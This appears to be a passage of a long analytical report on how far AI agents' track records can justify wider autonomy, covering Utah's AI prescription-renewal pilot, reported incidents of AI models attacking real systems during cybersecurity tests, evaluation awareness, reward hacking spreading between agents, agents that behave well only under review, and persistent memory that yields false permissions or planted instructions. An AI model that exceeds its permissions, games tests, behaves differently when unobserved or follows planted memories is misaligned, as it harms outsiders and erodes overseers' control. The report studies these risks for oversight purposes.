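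The 97% figure is too high if, as seems likely, the second doctor would have objected to some of the cases that the first accepted. The second doctor saw only those that the first had questioned. The 91% figure may be a little too low. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. If that is about nine times in ten, software could be as good as a doctor and still fail Legion's 98% test. The state should try the test on human doctors before applying it to software.

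The referrals give some idea of how well the software identifies cases that need a doctor. Doctors considered about 193 of the 280 referrals (69%) appropriate and the rest too cautious. If all 65 questioned renewals also needed a doctor, the software referred 75% of the cases it should have. If only the 22 renewals that neither doctor accepted needed one, it referred 90%. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would reduce needless referrals but could also make the software miss more necessary ones. The state's AI office has welcomed the caution and is in no hurry to reduce it.

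All of these figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the software had collected, so they could easily fail to notice if it had left out a question it should have asked.

Pharmacy records show which medicines a patient collected, but not a recent blood test or a new kidney problem. The May memorandum concedes that this history matters most in chronic illness, which the pilot treats, but recommends only encouraging patients to share their health records or book a free video appointment. The state argues that a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, and that pharmacists and online clinics already renew prescriptions with equally limited information. The comparison is fair on access to care, but a pharmacist who knows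 the customer has information the software lacks.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage, with doctors approving every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the next stage, but this conflicts with the signed agreement.

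### Who answers for a bad renewal

The state has agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against Doctronic for these renewals. It also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised. These renewals therefore lack the threat of losing a licence that applies to ordinary prescriptions.

Patients keep their right to sue. But the state's AI office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for the pilot's renewals, and the later slides list updated terms among the changes to the pilot. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes Mello as saying that courts haven't worked out who is liable in such cases, mostly because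 they haven't been asked to. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April it called on the state to suspend the program immediately, arguing that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, and that patients who renew without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made a similar argument. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk.

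The state refused the next day. In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), it pointed out that a doctor still approved every renewal. That answers the worry about patients in the first stage, but the board was objecting to where the program was heading. The state's better argument is that missing medication also does harm. Its May memorandum cites an estimate of 125,000 deaths a year in the United States associated with people not taking their medication as prescribed. But only some of those people stopped because a renewal was hard to get, and the pilot hasn't yet been shown to help them.

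Mello considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low-risk and worries more that approving one use of AI quickly leads to approving many. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that in October 2026 Utah allowed Nolla Health's AI to write first-time prescriptions for acne, under three stages of physician review. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, counts three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Doctronic's pilot, the model for these stages, was still in its first stage when its early results came out.

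## Whether a good record predicts good conduct

Utah's plan assumes that software that renews prescriptions well while doctors check every case will do as well once they check only a sample. The refund company makes the same assumption if it ends review after a good month. The assumption is fairly safe for ordinary mistakes, which probably don't depend on whether anyone is checking. It is much less safe when an agent's permissions prevent it from finishing a job.

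### Competence and integrity

An agent needs the competence to do its task and integrity, meaning that it keeps to what its operator authorised. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, makes the same distinction in its tests. Capability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment tests have to establish whether it will misbehave when it gets the chance. UK AISI considers establishing this a much harder scientific problem.

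Track records tend to mix good results with good conduct because they record results. Suppose a refund agent is allowed to pay up to $200, and a customer is owed $400. The agent finds a supervisor's password in an old email, uses it, and pays the $400. Since the customer was owed that amount, a log of right and wrong refunds counts this as a success. An agent that stopped and asked a clerk would get no credit in that log.

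A record of good conduct is also weak evidence if the agent never had the chance to behave badly. For example, an agent may never have opened a payment record because its account doesn't allow it. If the company then grants access because the agent's history is spotless, it is relying on a history that doesn't show how the agent behaves when it can open those records.

### An attack on a stranger's software

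In July 2026, UK AISI set several models a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

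Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models. It counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs as bad. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the episode in a simulation to study its cause. Agents on long jobs periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue the task, and separately asked it about the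 maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

An explicit prohibition therefore worked far better than facts from which the model could have inferred it, which is useful for companies to know when they write instructions for an agent. The prohibition might have worked even better in the operator's instructions, where such limits usually appear. But three in 25 is far too many for an irreversible action.

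Mythos 5 was not the only model whose actions differed from its answers. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models still showed a clear gap, all of them from Anthropic.

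Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which plenty of human programmers use. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a fake environment, although the year really was 2026. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that let the task continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it came from training that rewards finished tasks, though they say their evidence for this is indirect.

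On this evidence, an agent could say every time that it isn't allowed to open payment records to settle a dispute, and still open them. A company that checks its agent's integrity only by asking such questions could miss the misconduct.

### A new model starts a new record

Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and tested eight models on them. The middle column below shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column shows the main reason found in the model's written reasoning when it did not carry out an attack.

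| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

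The rate fell by a factor of about 200 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 0% to 7% to 32% as they became more capable. Predicting the next model's rate from the previous model's record would have been badly wrong in both cases.

The two zeros at the bottom of the table also mean different things. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that one would run into difficulties. GPT-5.5's clean record may therefore owe more to those difficulties than to restraint. A more skilful model with the same inclinations would have a worse record, and so might GPT-5.5 with better tools.

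These rates depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's own replica of a similar incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time, far more often than in AISI's challenges. Mythos 5 did worse than the two newer models in both sets of tests, but neither set gives a rate that a company could apply to its own work.

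For the refund company, this means keeping a separate count for each model. Suppose its agent has handled 500,000 requests without a leak, the last 100,000 of them on a new model. By the rule of three, the combined record supports an upper bound of 6 leaks per million requests, but the new model's record supports an upper bound of only 30 per million. The earlier 400,000 requests are mostly evidence about the tools and permissions.

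### Harder jobs and wider permissions

AISI's incident was not the first. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four others, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly and left the connection open. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

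Anthropic had audited its models before release and found nothing that warned of misconduct this serious. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether the environment was real and had no permitted way to succeed. A model's excellent record on tasks it can finish within the rules contains almost no information about what it does when it can't.

One of the four cases looks more like a misunderstanding about authority. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. A good record under a careful manager might therefore not predict that an agent like this would behave well under a vague one.

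Anthropic thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says their real-world impact was minimal.

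They are relevant to a refund company because of the kind of work involved. A Korean-language summary of the review on the PyTorchKR forum (2026) notes that the detailed cases arose in tasks such as searching the web and filling in forms. In most of them, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and went around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). According to the Korean summary, access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures, but it accepts that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

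The temptation in all these cases was to finish the job, and it can grow with the stakes. A $30 refund to the original card rarely meets an obstacle, while a disputed $3,000 refund may involve a locked account, a missing document and a customer who keeps writing back.

Suppose the refund agent can complete one in every 5,000 requests only by breaking a rule, and that it breaks the rule in a tenth of those cases. If each breach exposes payment records, the agent causes 20 severe errors per million requests, ten times the company's limit. Yet a trial of 2,000 requests has a 67% chance of including no such case. To show that the agent breaks the rule in fewer than 1% of such cases, the company needs about 300 of them without a breach, which takes 1.5 million requests, or four years.

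### When the agent suspects a test

Evaluators can save time by inventing 300 blocked requests and running them in an afternoon, but this works only if the agent treats an invented request like a real one.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose the refund agent never breaks the rule when it suspects a test, but breaks it in 10% of the blocked cases it takes for real. If it suspects a test in 90% of 300 staged cases, the company will see about three breaches and estimate a rate of 1%. The rate in real work could be 10%.

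AISI could not rule out an effect like this in its own results. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say with confidence whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising when they are being tested, though both may well be true.

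A model may also suspect that its surroundings are fake without concluding that anyone is testing its conduct, which can bias the result in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results. It may have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could get hurt, in which case 32% overestimates what it would do on the real internet. Even in a simulation, the attacks were outside its instructions.

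If models were as likely to suspect a test during real work as they are during testing, their good behaviour in tests might carry over. The little evidence available suggests that they are not. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model showed awareness of being in a simulation during real internal use.

They recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real, since Mythos 5 said the same while attacking a real person. Good conduct deserves less weight when the model has noted that it may be facing an alignment test. A company that stages blocked requests should therefore take any breach seriously but be less quickly reassured if it finds none.

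### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent that has earned a good record working alone may behave differently in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) covers 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting the reward for a task without doing it, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

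The first experiment gave single agents 20 programming problems, each in three versions: with its original tests, with a faulty test, or with two contradictory tests. Each of the four conditions had 180 agents. In one condition, agents saw only the task. In the other three, they also saw a working cheat, presented as unattributed code, as a teammate's accepted submission, or as an accepted submission with a higher score. A second experiment put agents in teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds. After each round, a shared record showed every teammate's submission and whether it had been accepted.

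Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

The agents may have taken an accepted cheat as a sign that the employer allowed it, as a new clerk might. This charitable explanation is incomplete at best, because labelling the cheat as rejected gave little protection. Most of the experiments used a single model and all of the ones described here involved code, so the size of the effect in customer service is unknown.

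Agents' tendency to copy each other's cheating, whatever its size, can cause trouble for a company that judges a team by adding up individual records. If each agent in a team of 16 has a 2% chance of cheating on its own initiative, there is a 28% chance that at least one will, and the rest may then copy it. Suppose one refund agent starts closing disputes by recording that the customer has agreed, without contacting the customer. If the other agents read the same log of past decisions, they may soon do the same, and the company would have had no warning if all 16 had clean records from working alone.

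AISI's replays offer weak evidence of something similar. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack in the 100 challenges, but they often continued the one that Mythos 5 had begun. The two results aren't directly comparable, because preparing an attack without delivering it was enough to count as continuing it. Still, an agent that wouldn't start something improper may continue it after reading in its notes that the work is half finished.

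### The case for relying on records

Still, most failures of agents at work are the kind that a record can reveal. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which concerns Anthropic's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it misunderstands what its action will affect, it follows instructions someone planted in the material it reads, or it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic's examples from its internal log of agents' misbehaviour include deleting shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and trying to alter a production database. Anthropic attributes all of these to overeagerness, and says it does not currently see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice.

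An overeager agent has no reason to hold back while the clerk is there. If it oversteps twice in its first 1,000 requests, it will probably keep overstepping at about that rate, and the company will find out while the clerk is still there to correct its mistakes.

The break-ins fit this picture better than one might expect. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models kept to their assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no sign that they tried to hide their actions. It also searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing, and found no other incident as serious. That is reassuring, but the total overstates how often models had the chance to break into outside computers, since they would need internet access and only 9.2 million transcripts showed enough sign of it for closer inspection. On AISI's one difficult challenge, by contrast, Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth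 of its runs.

Conduct has also improved between some models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model had a destructive-action rate of 18–25% in a set of coding tests, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's monitoring found that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on its older tests, in which models resorted to blackmail.

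This progress is real but uneven. Mythos 5 came after Mythos Preview but did worse than any other model in AISI's challenges. A rate below 0.01% could still be nearly 100 per million, which is good for minor overreach but very bad for leaks.

### An agent with bad aims would have a good record too

Now suppose an agent does have an aim its operator would object to, and is capable enough to see that it would lose its permissions if it misbehaved. It would process refunds correctly and stay within its limits for as long as it expected someone to check, so its record would look like that of an agent with no such aim.

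Bayesian inference shows that a record helps little with this. The company's agent could be one of three kinds: the sound agent from earlier, which makes one severe error per million requests; the careless one, which makes ten; or a third kind, which behaves like the sound agent while a clerk reviews its work and differently once the review ends. The company starts by giving the third kind a probability of 1% and the other two 49.5% each.

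| Kind of agent | At the start | After 100,000 clean requests | After an endless clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 49.5% | 70.1% | 98.0% |
| Careless | 49.5% | 28.5% | 0% |
| Sound only under review | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |

The clean record gradually rules out the careless agent, which makes the agent that is sound only under review slightly more likely. But however long the record grows, the sound agent remains 49.5 times as likely as the one that is sound only under review. That ratio depends entirely on the company's starting guess, and nobody has a good basis for that guess.

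Anthropic has watched a very large amount of agent behaviour without seeing this happen in practice. That is the strongest reply, but it is weak evidence because a successful agent of this kind would not show up in the logs. The idea is also not entirely hypothetical, since Anthropic has collected case studies in which agents pursued their own motivation against a user's instructions. Its examples of what to look for include altered records and a hidden code change. Neither the case studies nor the examples show how common such behaviour is.

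The calculation applies equally to a scheming agent and to one that has no aims of its own but behaves better when its surroundings resemble a test. AISI could not rule out the second case in the newer models. That possibility deserves a starting probability well above 1%.

An agent that behaves well only under review can't do harm unless it can tell that review has stopped. A company may reveal this by accident, for example by rewriting the agent's instructions to say that a clerk no longer checks its refunds.

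### Evidence that could tell them apart

The most direct evidence would come from monitoring real work without telling the agent. For one month, the refund company could tell its agent on a random half of requests that a clerk will review the result, and on the other half that nobody will. A clerk would in fact review all 30,000 requests, so customers would lose nothing, and the reviews would cost $60,000. If the agent broke a rule 15 times when it expected review and 45 times when it did not, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

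A difference like that would be a strong reason to keep the clerk. Finding no difference would be encouraging for common breaches, but 15,000 requests are far too few to draw any conclusions about leaks. The company would also be misleading its agent, and the comparison fails if the agent has learned not to believe what it reads about supervision.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5, when questioned about its break-in, was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. This shows that expecting an audience can affect what a model says, though the finding doesn't cover what it does.

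A record covers only the situations that happened to arise. Replaying one of them with a single fact changed shows whether the agent would act differently. Anthropic used replays to learn that Opus 4.7 responded to doubts about authorisation, and that Mythos 5 barely responded to signs that it was on the real internet until those signs became unmistakable. Replays also showed that an internal research model's good behaviour was partly luck. The model had stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most replays.

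Studying a model's internal activity could in principle reveal a difference that doesn't show in its conduct. So far it has produced only weak hints, such as signs that Mythos 5 may at times have been less sure that it was in a simulation than it claimed.

Most companies that use agents can't do this work themselves, so they depend on the developer and on any outside reviewers it gives access to. The terms of access vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR had only the internal report, so it could judge only whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic had chosen to report. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it made no redactions. For the break-ins, Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share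 confidential information with it. A review on these terms could find misconduct that the developer had missed.

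## What persistent memory adds to trust and what it puts at risk

A company knows when it replaced its agent's model, so it can start a new record from that day. But an agent with persistent memory stores information in one session and uses it in later ones, so it can change while its model and permissions stay the same. The refund agent might learn on Monday that one courier's tracking page is unreliable, which will help it on Tuesday. It might also conclude that managers don't mind late returns, which may be false.

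### Where an agent keeps what it remembers

A language model normally starts each session with the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, and no memory of earlier sessions. Anything it carries over must be stored outside the weights, unless developers change the weights.

The context window is the text a model can take in at one time: its instructions, the conversation so far and the results from its tools. Many agents also keep notes or files, which they read when a new session begins. If the notes grow too long, the agent can store them in a database and retrieve only the entries that look relevant. Further training can also build a lesson into the model's weights.

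| Where the memory is | Can a person read it? | Can a person correct it? | Can a person delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Yes, if the company saves a copy | Yes, during the session | It disappears when the session ends |
| Notes or files | Yes | Yes | Yes, but conclusions the agent drew from them may survive elsewhere |
| Database | Yes, though there may be too much to read | Yes, but the agent may still retrieve an older entry | As for notes |
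| Weights | No | Only by more training | Easily if the lesson is a separate add-on, otherwise with great difficulty |

An agent can lose part of its context even during a session, when it condenses its work into a summary. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites an email agent whose summary dropped its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

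Memory stored in a model's weights is the hardest kind to inspect, but it can work better than notes. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026), an agent reflected on each task it failed. Training the lesson into a small add-on to the model gave a success rate about 10 points higher than putting the same lesson in the context window. A company could remove the lesson by deleting the add-on, since the training leaves the rest of the model unchanged. But nobody can read the lesson in the add-on, and the add-on works only with the model it was made for.

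### What forgetting costs

Parents might forgive Baier's babysitter for painting the nursery purple once, because he will remember that they objected. An agent without memory may repeat a mistake after being corrected. If a clerk tells it that refunds on gift-card orders must go back to the gift card, the clerk will have to explain this again tomorrow. If the agent promises a customer that it will look at her case again on Friday, it won't remember to do so. It also won't remember that she asked the company never to phone her.

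The 2026 survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* gives the example of a debugging assistant that every Monday retries the fix that crashed the software the previous Friday. Researchers have run several experiments to measure how much memory helps agents avoid repeating such mistakes.

Kansal and colleagues took 185 tasks that their agent had already failed and set each one three more times. An agent that could only retry solved 9.7% of them all three times, while one with stored lessons solved 18.9%. Of the tasks each agent solved at the first new encounter, the retry-only agent also solved 43% at both later encounters, and the agent with stored lessons solved 67%.

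That is a real improvement, but the agent still failed at least once on four out of five tasks. Each time it meets a task, it also tries first without its lessons and loads one only after failing again. This is tolerable in programming, but a refund agent may have already sent the money by then.

Memory matters most when a task can't be done without it. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng et al., 2026) gave coding agents 32 sequences of four tasks and cleared everything except the stored records between tasks. Agents with correct records completed 91.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely, while agents with no records completed none. The tasks evidently needed facts that only the records held, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary work depends on stored records in this way.

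The gains are smaller on long jobs. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second agent that kept notes on the first one's progress and reminded it of things it seemed about to forget. Success on a customer-service benchmark rose from 55.0% to 61.8%, but a stronger model gained only about 2.5 points. The study tested memory within a single task, so it is only indirect evidence about memory across sessions.

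*MemoryArena* (2026) tests agents on chains of linked tasks, such as a series of purchases in which later choices depend on earlier ones. A memory system described in *Leto* (2026) raised success by 1.3 points on the first purchase and 7.3 points on the sixth, as one would expect if the gains came from memory. But it completed only 18% of the chains in full, which was the best result of any system compared.

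How an agent keeps its notes can also affect whether it repeats a mistake. In three worked cases in *AMBER* (2026), two agents tried a command that wasn't allowed. The agent that could only add to its notes never tried the command again. The other agent rewrote its notes as it went, lost the warning, and in one case issued the command eight times.

### A wrong memory can be worse than none

Peng and colleagues also ran 150 coding cases in which they changed a single stored record. For example, an agent might remember having permission to overwrite a shared code branch that the project has since protected.

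| The record | Correct and safe outcomes | Cases with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |

Deleting a suspect record made the agent much safer but hardly more useful, because the agent then lacked a fact it needed.

Many such errors come from facts that used to be true. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) examined 25 mistakes by agents that make personal recommendations and traced 16 of them to outdated memories the agent should have dropped.

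An agent can also damage good memories by condensing them. Many systems have the model rewrite its notes into shorter, general lessons as it gains experience. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports 43.2% accuracy for an agent that kept rewriting its memory and 76.6% for one that kept the raw records. The rewriting agent grouped unlike cases together and overgeneralized its lessons, and these errors compounded with each rewrite.

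### Old permissions that look current

For a company deciding how much autonomy to grant an agent, the most worrying errors are about what the agent is allowed to do. Cerruti and colleagues tested for these errors without any attacker. One model read a company's messages and kept a memory of who was allowed to do what. A second model received only that memory and a request to buy something, change a security setting or make a trade. The requests came in pairs that differed in one detail, which made one request in each pair unauthorised.

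In one case, a manager let a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then limited the permission to lunches. Later, an accounting record listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record did not grant permission, but the memory incorporated it, and the agent ordered refreshments.

When the first model built its memory from the whole history at once, the second carried out about 1% of unauthorised requests. When the first updated a structured memory bit by bit, as a working agent would, the second carried out 28% on average and 46% in finance. These failures came from errors in the memory. The second model acted on a false permission in 99.0% of trials, but when the researchers corrected the memory and changed nothing else, it carried out the unauthorised request in only one of 390 trials.

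The histories were invented and full of misleading restatements, so the rates would probably be lower in a real company. But the experiment shows that an agent can break a company's rules while faithfully following its permissions as it remembers them. Tests of the model's integrity would not reveal this problem.

### Other people's data and other people's text

An agent that remembers every customer can confuse one with another. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at a medical practice that answers one diabetic patient's question with details from another's records.

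To measure this, they froze copies of an agent's memory at intervals and put the same 40 requests to each copy. They counted a violation only if the agent with memory committed it, the same agent without memory did not, and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. Counting all violations over time would not have isolated the effect of memory. On a set of real emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations rose even for an agent with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive.

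Violations generally increased as memory grew. In simulated medical and university offices, systems that searched their whole history reached violation rates of roughly 30–50%, while one that favoured recent entries often stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates come from a stress test using requests chosen because they were likely to cause trouble. With randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but still rose as memory grew.

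Strangers can also plant content in an agent's memory. In *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), planted memories cut a measure of safety to 19.3% of its starting level within five sessions, and it had not recovered by the twentieth. Because a refund agent reads messages from strangers, the company should make sure that nothing a customer writes can become a rule the agent follows. Clean memories slightly improved safety in the same study, which conflicts with what Al-Tawaha and colleagues found. Whether the ordinary accumulation of memories does harm probably depends on how an agent stores and retrieves them, and on which failures the researchers count.

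### Drifting away from the agent that passed the test

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds and checked its safety every ten. Its safety held steady until round 60, then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted one unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. From this it had learned that refunds earn good ratings.

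This was one simulation of a model that is now old, with ten test requests at each check. A broader test used 40 invented histories in which a bad habit had received good feedback. Leading models of 2025 followed the habit in more than 60% of cases, against the interests of the user or the company. They never did so without the histories. An instruction to treat memories only as references cut the average rate from 72% to 51%, which is still far too high.

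The collapse at round 60 is a problem for a company that relies on a trial period, because an agent could pass the trial with an empty memory and then learn the wrong lesson a week after the clerk has gone.

### One exception and forty customers

Suppose the refund company accepts returns for 30 days. A customer returns an item on day 45 because she was in hospital, and a manager approves the refund. The agent writes in its notes, "Managers approve late returns when the customer has a good reason."

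About eight late requests arrive each day, and most people can think of a good reason for being late. The agent refunds 40 of them over the next five days before a clerk notices, which costs $8,000 at $200 each. If the agent's routine error rate was 0.5% before, it is now 1.3%, over the company's 1% limit, even though nobody has changed the model.

The table shows what various safeguards would have done.

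| Safeguard | Late refunds wrongly paid |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| The note names the manager who approved the exception | 40 |
| The note expires after seven days | 40 |
| A clerk reviews every payment and catches half of the errors | 20 |
| The note expires after 24 hours | 8 |
| The approval names one order, and software checks the order number before payment | 0 |

Naming the manager doesn't help, because she did approve something. Cerruti and colleagues tried a filter that kept only permissions from people entitled to give them, but some false permissions survived because the right person had approved something narrower. The filter also reduced the share of legitimate requests the agent carried out from 93% to 53%.

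An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but a very short one would also erase useful notes. The last safeguard works best because it doesn't depend on what the agent remembers. The manager's approval is stored in a system the agent can't edit, and reads: "Refund approved for this order only, after hospital stay; ends on payment." Ordinary code blocks any late refund without a matching approval.

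Deleting the note on the fifth day may not fix the problem. The agent's history still contains the 40 late refunds it paid, and it could easily infer the same rule from them again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction and reports associations between old and new lessons that are consistent with it. Cerruti and colleagues found a similar effect when they fed an agent's own log back into its memory. The model that maintained the memory created 171 permission records that cited only the log, compared with four when the added lines were neutral. The company should therefore mark the 40 refunds as errors or restore the memory to a copy from before the exception.

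### Does memory give an agent a reputation?

Someone who remembers her promises, and knows that others remember them too, has a reason to keep her word. Persistent memory might seem to give an agent the same reason. It could recall its promise to the customer on Friday, and customers could come to know it as an agent that keeps its promises.

The first half of this is reasonable, because an agent that stores its commitments can meet them, but the second half is harder to defend, because an agent still has no career to protect. Shajari (2026) argues in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that an agent should not keep its authority after a significant change, including a change to its memory, merely because its identity is the same.

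An agent's conduct depends on both its model and its memory, so a good record belongs to the combination. In the permission experiments, replaying the same memories with a different model changed the rate of unauthorised actions by less than one percentage point, which is some evidence that memory is what makes it the same agent. But Shao and colleagues found that models given the same misleading histories went wrong at clearly different rates.

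Copying an agent also makes its track record harder to rely on. Suppose the refund company makes 20 copies of its agent, memory included, for the Christmas rush. On the first morning, the original's good record applies equally to all 20. By January each has stored different things, and one may have picked up the rule about late returns. The company then has to decide which copies the record still applies to, and human reputations offer no precedent because people can't be copied.

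If an agent promises a customer an answer on Friday and the company erases the agent's memory on Wednesday, the company still owes her that answer because, for her practical purposes, the company made the promise.

A company can keep a reputation for a century while its entire staff changes, so a party can be treated as continuing without having a single continuous mind. It needs a stable identity, records it can't quietly erase and something to lose. People could provide these for an agent too, for instance through a registered identity, a list of commitments held by someone else and money set aside for claims. Customers would then have good grounds for dealing with the agent as a continuing party, mostly because of these arrangements and only slightly because of its own memory.

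### What a memory must satisfy before it supports a wider grant

A refund agent is probably safest with a small memory. The company's customer files can already hold the request not to phone and the promise about Friday, and clerks can read and correct them. If the company also wants the agent to keep its own notes, it should require them to be in text. Lessons stored in the model's weights may work better, but a manager can't read them to check what the agent has learned.

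Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management*, want every item in an agent's memory to carry its source and time. A clerk could then see, for example, that an agent's rule about late returns comes from one conversation in March, but not whether the rule still holds. As *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) explains, a memory can cite its source correctly even after a newer record has replaced that source.

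So the agent should also check important memories against current records before it acts. Peng and colleagues built a system that works out which stored records a proposed action depends on, verifies them or asks a person, and saves the correction. In the 150 cases, agents that used it started from wrong records but reached the correct outcome 93.3% of the time and took no unsafe actions.

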